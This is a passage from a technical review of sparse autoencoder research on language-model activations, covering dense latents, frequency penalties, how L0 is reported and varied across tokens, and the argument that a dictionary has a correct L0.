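The share can be much larger. Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, released ReLU dictionaries for Pythia-70M and noticed a spike of frequently firing latents in the later layers. They suspected that these latents were uninterpretable but made the reconstruction scores misleadingly good. A reader asked what effect removing them would have, and the reply described a test on layer 3 that deleted every latent firing on more than 3.8% of tokens.

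| Dictionary for layer 3 | Latents | Mean L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,192 | 175.3 | 90.2% |
| After deleting the 2,041 most frequent latents | 6,151 | just under 40 | 77.9% |
| A wider one, trained with three times the L1 penalty | 32,768 | 39.9 | 76.5% |

The deleted latents made up a quarter of the dictionary and had supplied about 135 of its 175 active latents per token. They fired on 6.6% of tokens on average, so many of them were not dense by the 10% rule. The pruned dictionary recovered more of the loss than the wider dictionary did, and more than the roughly 72% predicted before the test, but its squared error was worse than the wider dictionary's. According to the reply, this suggests that frequent latents help to reconstruct parts of the activation vector that the language model hardly uses.

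The evidence for that reading is weak. After the deletion, the dictionary failed to recover 22.1% of the loss, up from 9.8%, so the deleted latents did matter to the model's predictions. The wider dictionary was also a poor comparison, because only 23% of its latents ever fired and Marks and Mueller thought its penalty was too strong. A better control would have deleted rarer latents until L0 fell by the same amount. Marks and Mueller also suspected, with very low confidence, that the spike came from their training schedule, which restarted dead latents shortly before the end of training and left them little time to become selective. The deleted latents may therefore not be typical of dense latents in later dictionaries.

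A high L0 can make most of a dictionary's latents dense. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE allowed $k$ active latents could learn the $k$ directions that explain the most variance and leave them on all the time, as in principal component analysis. This solution becomes competitive as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. To look for such solutions, they averaged the firing frequencies of the 768 densest latents in each dictionary. They found signs of them at $k = 256$ and clear evidence at $k = 512$, where the error also stopped depending much on dictionary width and the latents seemed noticeably less interpretable. The narrowest dictionary had only 2,048 latents, so with 512 active at a time, they had to fire on an average of 25% of tokens.

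### What dense latents represent

A few dense latents also appear in sparse dictionaries, so large $k$ cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues inspected the densest latents in a variety of dictionaries for GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same ones. One fires on about 40% of tokens, more strongly on later tokens in the text. Another fires on about 35%, more strongly on earlier ones. A third (30%) marks the first token, and a fourth (20%) responds to repetitive material such as series of dates. Together, these four would fill an average of 1.25 of the 32 places per token in a dictionary with $k = 32$.

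Every token has a position, so a latent for position will almost inevitably fire on many tokens. But the first-token and repetition latents also had many weaker activations that made no sense, and each seemed always to be paired with another latent that pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues guessed that training had failed to find a better solution, and that the second latent cancelled the stray activations of the denser one.

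Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) that dense latents reflect something in the language model. Their main experiment used TopK dictionaries for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activation vectors and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result was the same at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

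This is good evidence that dense latents come from a particular part of the activation space and that training doesn't scatter them at random, but weaker evidence that the language model uses that part. The control matched the number of latents, but the dense subspace may well hold more of the variance, and any direction with high variance on most tokens would attract latents that fire on most tokens.

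Sun and colleagues also confirmed that dense latents come in opposite pairs. For each pair of latents, they multiplied the cosine between the two encoder directions by the cosine between the two decoder directions. Each latent's score was its largest product with any other latent. An opposite pair has both cosines near −1, so its product is near 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern held for both JumpReLU and TopK, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

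Such pairs can arise without any failure, because activations cannot be negative and one latent can therefore cover only one direction along a line. A quantity that varies above and below a middle value, like position in a text, needs a second latent for the opposite direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues, contrary to Gao and colleagues' guess, that opposite pairs follow from optimal dictionary learning when latents must be non-negative. The theory also fits Sun and colleagues' finding that dense latents fire on no more than about half of all tokens. A companion workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), reports that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token. This rules out the cancelling explanation for these pairs, because a latent can cancel its partner's stray activation only when both are active.

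Both kinds of evidence suggest an obvious fix, which is to allow latents to take negative values. Sun and colleagues found that the pairs disappear when TopK selects by absolute value. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a dictionary of signed latents represented synthetic opposite pairs with half as many latents as an ordinary one. But merging a pair doesn't lower L0, because its members never fire together and the merged latent fires whenever either of them would have. Two latents that each fire on 50% of tokens become one that fires on every token.

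The workshop paper also reports that dictionaries trained from different random starting points had dense latents that spanned the same subspace, but the individual latents differed. Sun and colleagues accept that dense latents may span the model's true dense directions without aligning with any of them, because latents that are so often active together can be mixed without worsening the reconstruction. An explanation of one dense latent may therefore describe an arbitrary direction in that subspace.

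Even so, Sun and colleagues identified six kinds of dense latent in the published JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

| Kind | What the latent follows | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Start of text in all layers, the others mostly before layer 10 |
| Context-binding | The topic of a passage, with a different topic in each text | Middle layers |
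| Nullspace | Directions that barely affect the predicted token directly | Studied in layer 25 |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as against function words | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | One opposite pair |

The evidence is strongest for alphabet latents. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Layer 25 has 21 alphabet latents, which make up a fifth of its dense latents, so it has about 105 dense latents in total. Together they must add more than 10 to the layer's mean L0.

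Nullspace latents account for another 40% of the dense latents in that layer. People cannot tell from the text what makes them fire. But removing the direction of one pair of these latents changed the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the scaling step before the output. The pair therefore seems to help regulate the model's confidence, though other nullspace latents had no such effect.

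The context-binding latents are the most unusual. Sun and colleagues took pairs of opposite latents and pushed the model's activations towards one member of a pair while the model continued a text. They then asked a second language model whether the continuation was closer to passages where that latent had fired or to passages where its opposite had. For the pairs that responded best, the second model judged 2–5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may store whatever the current topic is, though Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a general meaning that nobody has recognised.

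The evidence from Sun and colleagues supports only part of their title, "Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs". They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they expect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The latents for the first principal component have no known meaning, and changing L0 or the width neither removed them nor produced many more. The work does establish that firing on more than 10% of tokens doesn't prove that a latent is defective, and that a dense latent can matter to the model even when its meaning can't be read from the text.

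### A penalty on firing frequency

While that work was under way, researchers at Google DeepMind were trying to get rid of dense latents. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), start from the fact that an L0 penalty limits only the average firing frequency. Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Apart from constant factors, the penalty is

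$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{D} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of latent $i$ in the training batch. For latents well below the chosen frequency $p_0$, the bracket is close to 1 and the penalty is the ordinary one on L0. Above $p_0$ the squared term takes over. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the narrow dictionary of 100 latents has a penalty of 300 and the wide one a penalty of 51.5, though both have a mean L0 of 50. They decided against the simpler choice of penalising only the square, because it puts too little pressure on rare latents and pulls all frequencies towards the average.

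They trained dictionaries of 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty removed nearly all the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution largely unchanged. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated dictionaries. *Jumping Ahead* had suggested that JumpReLU might outperform the Gated design because of its dense latents, and this result makes that explanation less likely.

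The effect on interpretability was mixed. Automated scores averaged over all latents showed no clear pattern. When the researchers weighted each latent by its firing frequency, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, while Gated dictionaries did best at low L0. Beyond a certain L0, the weighted scores of the new dictionaries rose with L0 while those of other designs fell, and the researchers had no good explanation for this.

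A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The reader argued that dense latents might be the axes of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature. If so, forcing them apart would move the dictionary further from the model's real features, even if interpretability scores rose. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, noting that the ordinary sparsity penalty is at least connected to description length.

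The authors largely agreed. They had already warned in their post that the penalty might only split each dense latent into several rarer ones that were just as hard to interpret. However, they defended ad hoc training methods, arguing that these often work well in machine learning if the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader accepted the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what people care about. Sun and colleagues make the same complaint about ad hoc penalties.

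For example, a latent that fires on 50% of tokens might split into ten that each fire on 5%, with no two firing on the same token.

| | One latent, on 50% of tokens | Ten latents, on 5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to mean L0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bits to say which fire, each latent coded separately | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| Frequency penalty with $p_0 = 0.1$ | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The split leaves L0 unchanged, increases description length and reduces the frequency penalty. It is an improvement if the original latent mixed ten separate features, since researchers want a latent for each, but not if the latent tracked a single signal such as position, since the new latents then divide a continuous quantity into arbitrary pieces. All three measures are the same in both cases. Description length does penalize needless splitting, but it is also lower for the narrow dictionary of 100 latents, so it is not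 a reliable guide to density either.

The dispute has practical consequences, because Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) states that every dictionary in the release was trained with an added frequency penalty. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A signal present on every token now needs at least ten latents, unless the dictionary leaves it in the reconstruction error. The alphabet and position latents that Sun and colleagues found in the Gemma 2 dictionaries therefore cannot have single counterparts of the same density in the new ones. McDougall and colleagues found that the more frequent of the remaining latents were still slightly less interpretable.

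### Ways to report dense latents

Researchers can report sparsity accurately without settling what dense latents are. They can split L0 into two parts, the summed frequencies of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and the summed frequencies of the rest. For the Pythia dictionary, leaving out latents above a similar cut-off of 3.8% reduced L0 from 175 to 40, and "135 + 40" describes the dictionary much better than either 175 or 40. Reporting only the second part would give the narrow dictionary a perfect L0 of 0, because all its latents are dense. If only the second part is plotted against reconstruction error, the error needs to be measured with the dense latents deleted, as with thresholded L0.

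A histogram of firing frequencies needs no cut-off, and it would have shown the difference in every example where mean L0 failed, except where many latents fire on the same tokens. It usually counts latents, so 78 dense ones among 131,000 make a bar too short to see unless the axis is logarithmic. Weighting each latent by its firing frequency solves this, because each bar's area is then its contribution to L0.

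Frequency bands also help when reporting other results. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies how reliably a latent responds to paraphrased text, and groups latents as rare (0.5% to 5% of tokens), medium (5% to 50%) or common. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. The paper measured frequencies on separate text, so the grouping did not depend on the test data. The names of such bands are hard to interpret without their numerical limits. Here, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens is only "medium", and the average latent in a wide dictionary fires too seldom to count as "rare".

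Neither the split count nor the histogram says whether the dense latents make sense. For that, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith recommend a frequency-weighted interpretability score alongside the plain average. If latent $i$ has a score of $s_i$, the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The denominator is mean L0, and the result is the expected score of a latent when we pick one of the activations in the data at random. Suppose 100 latents each fire on 30% of tokens and score 0, while the other 16,284 latents score 0.8 and together add an average of 20 active latents per token. The plain average is 0.795, but the weighted average is only 0.32, because on average 30 of the 50 latents active on a token are unintelligible.

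The weighted score is also useful in the dispute over splitting. If a dense latent splits into ten rarer ones that divide its tokens between them and are equally hard to interpret, the ten have the same combined weight as the original, so the score doesn't change even though the histogram shows fewer dense latents. The higher weighted scores under the frequency penalty are therefore some evidence that the penalty did more than split dense latents in this way.

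That evidence depends on the accuracy of the interpretability scores. Gao and colleagues found that their method of explaining latents by short patterns of tokens did well on the very dense dictionary with 2,048 latents and $k = 512$, because it is easy to predict that a latent will fire if it nearly always does. Their method checked only whether a latent was active. It is harder to do well this way on the DeepMind score, which compares predicted and actual strengths. A score can also be too low. A context-binding latent that represents a casino in one text and a press conference in another would fail any test that asks for one explanation across many texts, and weighting by frequency would make that failure count for more.

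## Mean L0 and the spread across tokens

Mean L0 doesn't show how activity is distributed across tokens or across latents. A TopK dictionary with $k = 32$ and a BatchTopK dictionary with a mean L0 of 32 have the same horizontal position on a sparsity–reconstruction plot. The TopK dictionary uses 32 latents on practically every token, so a histogram of its per-token L0 is a single bar. The BatchTopK dictionary only has to average 32 latents per token over a batch, so its histogram can be spread out.

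Bussmann and colleagues plotted the L0 of individual tokens for a BatchTopK dictionary. Some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. A peak at the low end came from the beginning-of-sequence token, which marks the start of every text.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) describes two related designs. In the earlier table of ticks, with tokens as rows and latents as columns, TopK fixes the number of ticks in every row. Mutual Choice, which works like BatchTopK, fixes only the total number. Feature Choice fixes the number in every column, so it sets each latent's firing frequency and lets L0 vary from token to token. The histogram of L0 for these designs has two peaks. Most tokens lie near the peak at the higher L0, and the beginning-of-sequence token accounts for the other, at about 10 latents. The activation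 vector at this token is always the same, so a single latent could reproduce it.

### Why a varying count lowers the error

Suppose a dictionary's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so that each omitted latent adds the square of its activation to the error. The table compares two ways of dividing six active latents between two tokens.

| | Easy token | Hard token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
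| Positive pre-activations | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | |
| Kept by TopK, $k = 3$ | 6, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 4 | L0 = 3 |
| Squared error | 1 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Kept by BatchTopK, $k = 3$ | 6 | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | L0 = 3 |
| Squared error | 6 | 0 | 3 |

BatchTopK reconstructs the easy token worse and the hard one much better, and the average error falls by two thirds. On the plot, the BatchTopK point would look like a much better dictionary, even though the encoder and the directions are the same in both cases. The size of the effect depends on how much the tokens differ, and there would be no gain if both had the same pre-activations.

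Measured differences between the two designs are much smaller. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, BatchTopK's error on three layers of GPT-2 small was 2–6% lower than TopK's at an L0 of 32, 64 or 128, and 6–10% lower at 256.

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating the effect of allocation. They trained a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and ran it first with exactly 64 latents on every token, then with a threshold that gave a mean L0 of 64. Letting the count vary increased the explained variance by only 0.0013. The same change reduced a TopK dictionary's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, presumably because its training never compared activations on different tokens. Allocation therefore added little once the BatchTopK dictionary was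 trained, though it may also have influenced which latents the dictionary learned. Researchers would need to run both designs under the same rule to find out whether one has learned better latents.

BatchTopK also assumes that larger activations matter more, even across different tokens. If all the easy token's pre-activations were twice as large, the easy token would keep two latents and the hard token four, although neither token's content had changed. Ayonrinde removes this effect by rescaling every input to length 1.

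### Special tokens and the shape of the distribution

A special token affects the mean more when passages are short. Suppose a dictionary with a fixed threshold has a mean L0 of 32 on passages of 64 tokens, with one latent active on the opening marker. The other 63 tokens then average 32.5. If ordinary tokens had the same average in prompts of ten tokens, the mean would be 29.3.

Special tokens can raise the mean much further than they can lower it, because the number of latents active on a token cannot fall below zero but can reach the thousands. If the opening marker activates 2,000 latents and the other 127 tokens in a passage activate 32 each, the mean is 47.4, while the median is still 32.

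Other summaries can distinguish dictionaries with the same mean. Here are three invented distributions over 100 tokens.

| L0 of the tokens | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Average over activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 at 1, 75 at 25, 20 at 66 | 32 | 25 | 66 | 66 | 41.9 |
| 95 at 20, 5 at 260 | 32 | 20 | 20 | 260 | 117.5 |

The median describes what a reader meets on a typical token, and the upper percentiles show how long the longest lists of latents are. The last column is for a researcher who starts from a latent and looks at the tokens on which it fires. Crowded tokens contain more activations, so this researcher meets them more often. If we pick an activation at random instead of a token, the expected L0 of its token is

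$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L_0^2]}{\mathbb{E}[L_0]} = \text{mean} + \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}$$

In the third row, an activation has on average about 116 others beside it, although 95% of tokens have only 20 active latents.

These figures don't show which tokens activate the most latents. Separate averages for punctuation, names, computer code and special markers would help show whether the spread depends on content. Position in the text may matter too. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of language models' activations, roughly the number of independent ways activations at a given position vary between texts. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. They argue that SAEs wrongly assume the number of concepts needed stays about the same throughout a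 text. TopK does fix the number of active latents. The other designs apply the same rule at every position but can still use more latents later in the text, and a plot of L0 against position would show whether they do.

### From a batch budget to a threshold

In the example above, the hard token keeps five latents in a batch with the easy token, but it would keep only three in a batch with a copy of itself. Because the number depends on the rest of the batch, researchers switch to a single fixed threshold after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats this practice as standard. Bussmann and colleagues set the threshold by averaging the smallest active value from each of many batches.

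*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the thresholded form equivalent, but the two rules can give different counts. If the threshold is 3, the smallest value kept in the example, a batch of hard tokens has a mean L0 of 5 instead of 3. The training budget $k$ fixes mean L0 only during training. The same dictionary can have a higher mean L0 on text that strongly activates more latents, as technical papers might, so L0 has to be measured again on the text under study with the threshold in place.

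*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each latent so that its counts of which latents fire together are reproducible. It calibrates these thresholds on 5 million tokens so that each latent fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. Mean L0 therefore stays about the same, but the L0 of an individual token can change.

### Setting the count for each input

*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) calls the variation in L0 across tokens under BatchTopK "largely incidental", because several high activations on one token may reflect redundancy or noise. SoftSAE uses a small network to predict how many latents each input needs, and penalises the average prediction if it exceeds a budget. During most of training, latents have weights between 0 and 1 instead of being fully on or off. This let the dictionary get around the budget by storing information in latents with tiny weights,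 so the last phase of training uses ordinary TopK selection.

Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, base the number of active features on how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini score 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 for complexity, including vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector, to predict the score from a passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72, about the same as those of two nonlinear methods. A smooth function converts the predicted score into a number of active features between 20 and 320. On eight language models, AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other designs at equal sparsity.

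AdaptiveK gives more complex passages more latents, but its conversion function guarantees this, so it is not evidence that they need more. Yao and colleagues report a test that casts doubt on how much the adaptation contributes. On Gemma 2 2B, a steeper function widened the range of latent counts from 143–225 to 58–315. The variance explained rose only from 73.8% to 74.2%, even though the average count rose from 188 to 232. If AdaptiveK's advantage came from matching the count to complexity, widening the range should have helped more. Shuffling the counts among passages would test this directly.

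The training data also limit the result. Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK and the designs it was compared with only on the last tokens of those 250,000 passages, whereas SAEBench used 500 million tokens, so designs that learn slowly may have been at a disadvantage. Because the score describes a whole passage, the probe isn't trained to distinguish a comma from a technical term beside it. On Gemma 2 9B, the count was 267 at the tenth token and 290 at the thousandth.

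*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* introduces approximate feature activation (AFA), which derives the count from geometry instead. If the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the L2 norm of the code equals the length of the activation vector. The top-AFA design therefore adds latents, strongest first, until the two lengths match as closely as possible. The paper proves a bound on the mismatch when directions are not quite perpendicular. For its dictionaries of 12,288 latents, however, the bound puts an upper limit on the code's length only if every inner product between directions is below about 0.00008. This is impossible in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, where at least one pair among that many directions must have an inner product of 0.035 or more.

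Top-AFA has no $k$ to tune, but it adds a loss term that pushes the two lengths together, and the coefficient of that term has much the same role. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, mean L0 was 2,037 at the recommended coefficient, 1,110 at half that value and 315 at a quarter. A code with 2,037 active latents in a space of 768 dimensions is hardly sparse, and TopK reached about the same error with half as many active latents. At an L0 of 315, top-AFA's error was five times that of TopK with $k = 256$.

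Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, also do without $k$. They use sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from the latents' scores so that the positive remainders add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1.9 and 0.2 leave two latents active, while scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.2 leave only one. The L1 norm of the remainders is therefore always 1, but L0 can vary. On GPT-2 small, their autoencoder had lower reconstruction error than TopK at all four widths tested, but the results table does not give L0, so the improvement may come from using more latents.

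### Running a dictionary at a different budget

A researcher may want ten latents per token for a quick reading and a hundred for a faithful reconstruction. Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries with $k$ at 32, 64 and 128, then ran them at other values. The dictionaries performed poorly when $k$ was lower than in training. As $k$ was reduced from 128, the number of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000 grew. A latent that usually ranks fiftieth on its tokens almost never fires when only the top 32 are kept. At higher values, BatchTopK dictionaries continued to improve between 128 and 512 active latents, which Balagansky and colleagues attribute to the number of active latents varying across tokens during training.

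Their own method, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary for all budgets up to 128. Its loss averages the reconstruction errors from using the strongest latent alone, the strongest two, and so on. Averaging only every eighth reconstruction error worked equally well. This dictionary matched or beat the separately trained dictionaries at every budget up to 128, and fewer of its latents stopped activating as $k$ decreased. Its automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 as at 32, whereas TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries trained at 128 scored lower than those trained at 32.

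Such a dictionary appears as a curve on the sparsity–reconstruction plot, and the user can change its L0. Even for ordinary dictionaries, a single point shows only performance at one L0. Two that reconstruct equally well at an L0 of 128 may differ greatly at 32.

### A fixed count or one that follows the content

A fixed count makes the effort of reading each token predictable, and it rules out the third distribution in the table above, where the median is low but some tokens have 260 active latents. It also makes codes easier to compare, since every token has the same budget. But the count then carries no information about the token. If the count is fixed at 32, the latents active on a beginning-of-sequence marker are mostly filler, and 32 may be too few to fully represent a dense technical term.

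When the number of active latents can vary, an SAE can use more of them for inputs that contain more to describe. Stępień and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a picture of a flying eagle with one of a happy man in sunglasses showing his lobsters. Lu and colleagues likewise value SAEs for using more latents where the data have more complex structure. Lubana and colleagues also argue from geometry that if the activations around a point vary in at least as many independent directions as there are latents in the budget, an accurate dictionary must switch to a different set of latents somewhere nearby. Two almost identical inputs can then be described by different latents.

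This argument favours a variable count only if the count follows content, and there is still little evidence that it does. The clearest case is the beginning-of-sequence token, which is unusual because its activation never changes. The count can also follow size instead of content, since BatchTopK can give a token more latents merely because its activations are larger. For reading individual tokens, a variable count is probably still better if the inputs are on a common scale and the count has an upper limit, because no fixed count can suit tokens as different as a marker and a technical term. Even a count that suits a token overall may be too low for some latents and too high for others.

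## Whether a dictionary has a correct L0

Someone has to choose the average L0, however a design divides its latents among tokens. Most papers treat this choice as a trade-off, in which lowering L0 makes codes easier to read but worsens reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that a dictionary has one correct L0, and that training at any other value produces the wrong latents.

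The argument that a dictionary has a correct L0 rests on three premises. The first is that an activation vector is a sum of the directions of discrete features, each either present or absent. The second is that the average number of features present is therefore a definite quantity, called the true L0. The third is that a dictionary with an L0 below this number can reduce its error by blending features that tend to occur together, so training will blend them. The first two premises are assumptions about language models. The third is about training, and researchers can test it with synthetic data because they decide which features are active.

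### Two toy experiments

The smaller experiment has five perpendicular features that each fire with probability 0.4, for a true L0 of 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK dictionary trained at an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started a second dictionary at the correct solution and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0. The dictionary moved away from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of feature 0, but none of one another's features.

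When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative. This may be the more troubling case, because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative Harry Potter component, so steering a model with that latent would also push it away from Harry Potter. The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

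The larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features with random correlations. Their firing probabilities fall from 0.345 to 0.05, and the true L0 is 11. (The stated probabilities add up to only 9.9, so the features presumably fire a little more often than stated.)

| L0 during training | Latents at the end |
|---|---|
| 5 | All mix features, especially those for frequent features |
| 11 | All correct |
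| 18 | Many correct, others mix features |
| Lowered from 20 to 11 | Correct |
| Raised from 2 to 11 | Many still wrong |

In the last two rows, L0 changed over the first 25,000 steps and stayed at 11 for the final 5,000. A longer final phase might have repaired more of the damage in the last row, but the contrast between the two rows suggests that approaching the target from above is safer. Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe already does this, because its sparsity penalty starts at zero and increases.

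### Why training favours mixed latents

At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary, when allowed only five latents per sample, had an error of 4.88. Two features are enough to show why. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with sizes $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit leaves room only for latent $i$. If latent $i$ points exactly along its own feature, the error is $m_j^2$. Tilting it slightly towards feature $j$, to the direction $(f_i + \varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$, changes the error to

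$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

which has a slope of $-2 m_i m_j$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. The tilt also does harm on tokens where feature $j$ is absent or where both latents fire, but that harm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. If both features have size 1, a tilt of 0.1 saves 0.198 on a token where latent $j$ is shut out. It costs 0.010 where feature $j$ is absent and 0.020 where both latents fire. A tilt of 0.01 saves about 0.02 and costs at most 0.0002. However rarely latent $j$ is shut out, some tilt is small enough to pay.

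Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for any number of perpendicular features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the average error if a latent ever fires on a token where another active feature's latent is kept from firing. Larger changes to the dictionary can reduce the error further. In their worked example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of samples and together with feature 2 on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. With a separate latent for each feature, the average error is 0.4. Blending the two features in the first latent, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, reduces it to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the combination would have no error.

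The theorem doesn't quite match the experiments. It predicts a positive tilt for any two features that sometimes occur together, whether or not they are correlated. But in the five-feature model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found no mixing when the correlation was zero and negative mixing when it was negative. They suggest that the correlation determines the sign of the slope, but $m_i$ and $m_j$ are both positive, so the slope is always negative.

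A more likely explanation is the decoder's bias, which the theorem leaves out. The bias can add the average missing amount of feature $j$ to every reconstruction. Latent $i$ then only has to correct for how much more or less often than usual feature $j$ is missing when latent $i$ fires, which does depend on the correlation. In an earlier experiment that supports this, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the first feature cleanly, and the bias included the second feature with a size of 0.2, exactly the probability that the second feature fired. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent itself absorbed part of it.

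They called this mixing "feature hedging" and attributed it to dictionaries with too few latents. It differs from feature absorption, in which a latent for American cities does not fire on "New York" because a more specific latent fires instead. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider dictionaries, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse in narrower ones. *Sparse but Wrong* treats a low L0 as a second cause of hedging.

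Because the theorem's condition concerns single tokens, it also applies to TopK whenever any token has more than $k$ active features, even if $k$ equals the average. If the five features in the small model were independent, 32% of samples would have three or more active, so in the theorem's setting a TopK dictionary with $k = 2$ would still gain from mixing. BatchTopK largely avoids this problem by using more latents on samples with more active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK but expect their results to carry over.

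### Plots that reject the right dictionary

The errors of 2.73 and 4.88 are two points on a sparsity–reconstruction plot. To draw the full curves, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the correct dictionary's directions fixed and varied how many latents it could use. The trained dictionary had the lower error at every L0 below 11, even at an L0 of 1, where its latents were almost unrelated to the features.

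*The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the experiment, identifies two assumptions behind plots of reconstruction error against L0: that lower error at the same L0 means a better dictionary, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as another. The toy model contradicts both. A training method that found a language model's exact features would look like a failure if it were compared with other methods at too low an L0.

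When L0 is at or above its true value, the correct dictionary can use enough latents to reconstruct nearly everything, so no one would reject it based on the plot. How strong the objection is therefore depends on whether published comparisons used L0 values below the true one.

### What goes wrong above the true L0

A dictionary with too many active latents has a different problem, which is that many wrong answers are as good as the right one. Suppose exactly one of two perpendicular features is present on each token, so the true L0 is 1, but the dictionary may use two latents. Let the latents point along $f_1 - 0.3f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.3f_1$. Then

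$$f_1 = \frac{(f_1 - 0.3f_2) + 0.3\,(f_2 - 0.3f_1)}{0.91}$$

and the same formula with the features exchanged gives $f_2$. Both reconstructions are exact, and any number between 0 and 1 would work in place of 0.3. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that, without enough sparsity, infinitely many dictionaries reach a low error without recovering the features. Here the error doesn't push training away from the correct dictionary, as it does when L0 is too low. It just gives training no reason to stay there, which may be why dictionaries that start too high can recover.

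In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on synthetic data. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight active on average. The dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Training for twice as long hardly changed the latents.

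In this experiment, the dictionary with the lowest L0 did not have the best latents. Among five penalty strengths tested on the same data, the lowest L0 was about 75, against a true L0 of 6. In that dictionary, the median feature had a cosine of 0.51 with its closest latent. The best median, 0.73, came from a dictionary with an L0 of about 115. Some of the active latents may be negligible, since the count includes any activation above 0.00000001. Even the strongest penalty was mild, because it would shrink an isolated activation by only 0.01 when the features have sizes of 1 to 2. A much stronger one might have produced a different result.

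### The decoder cosine-similarity test

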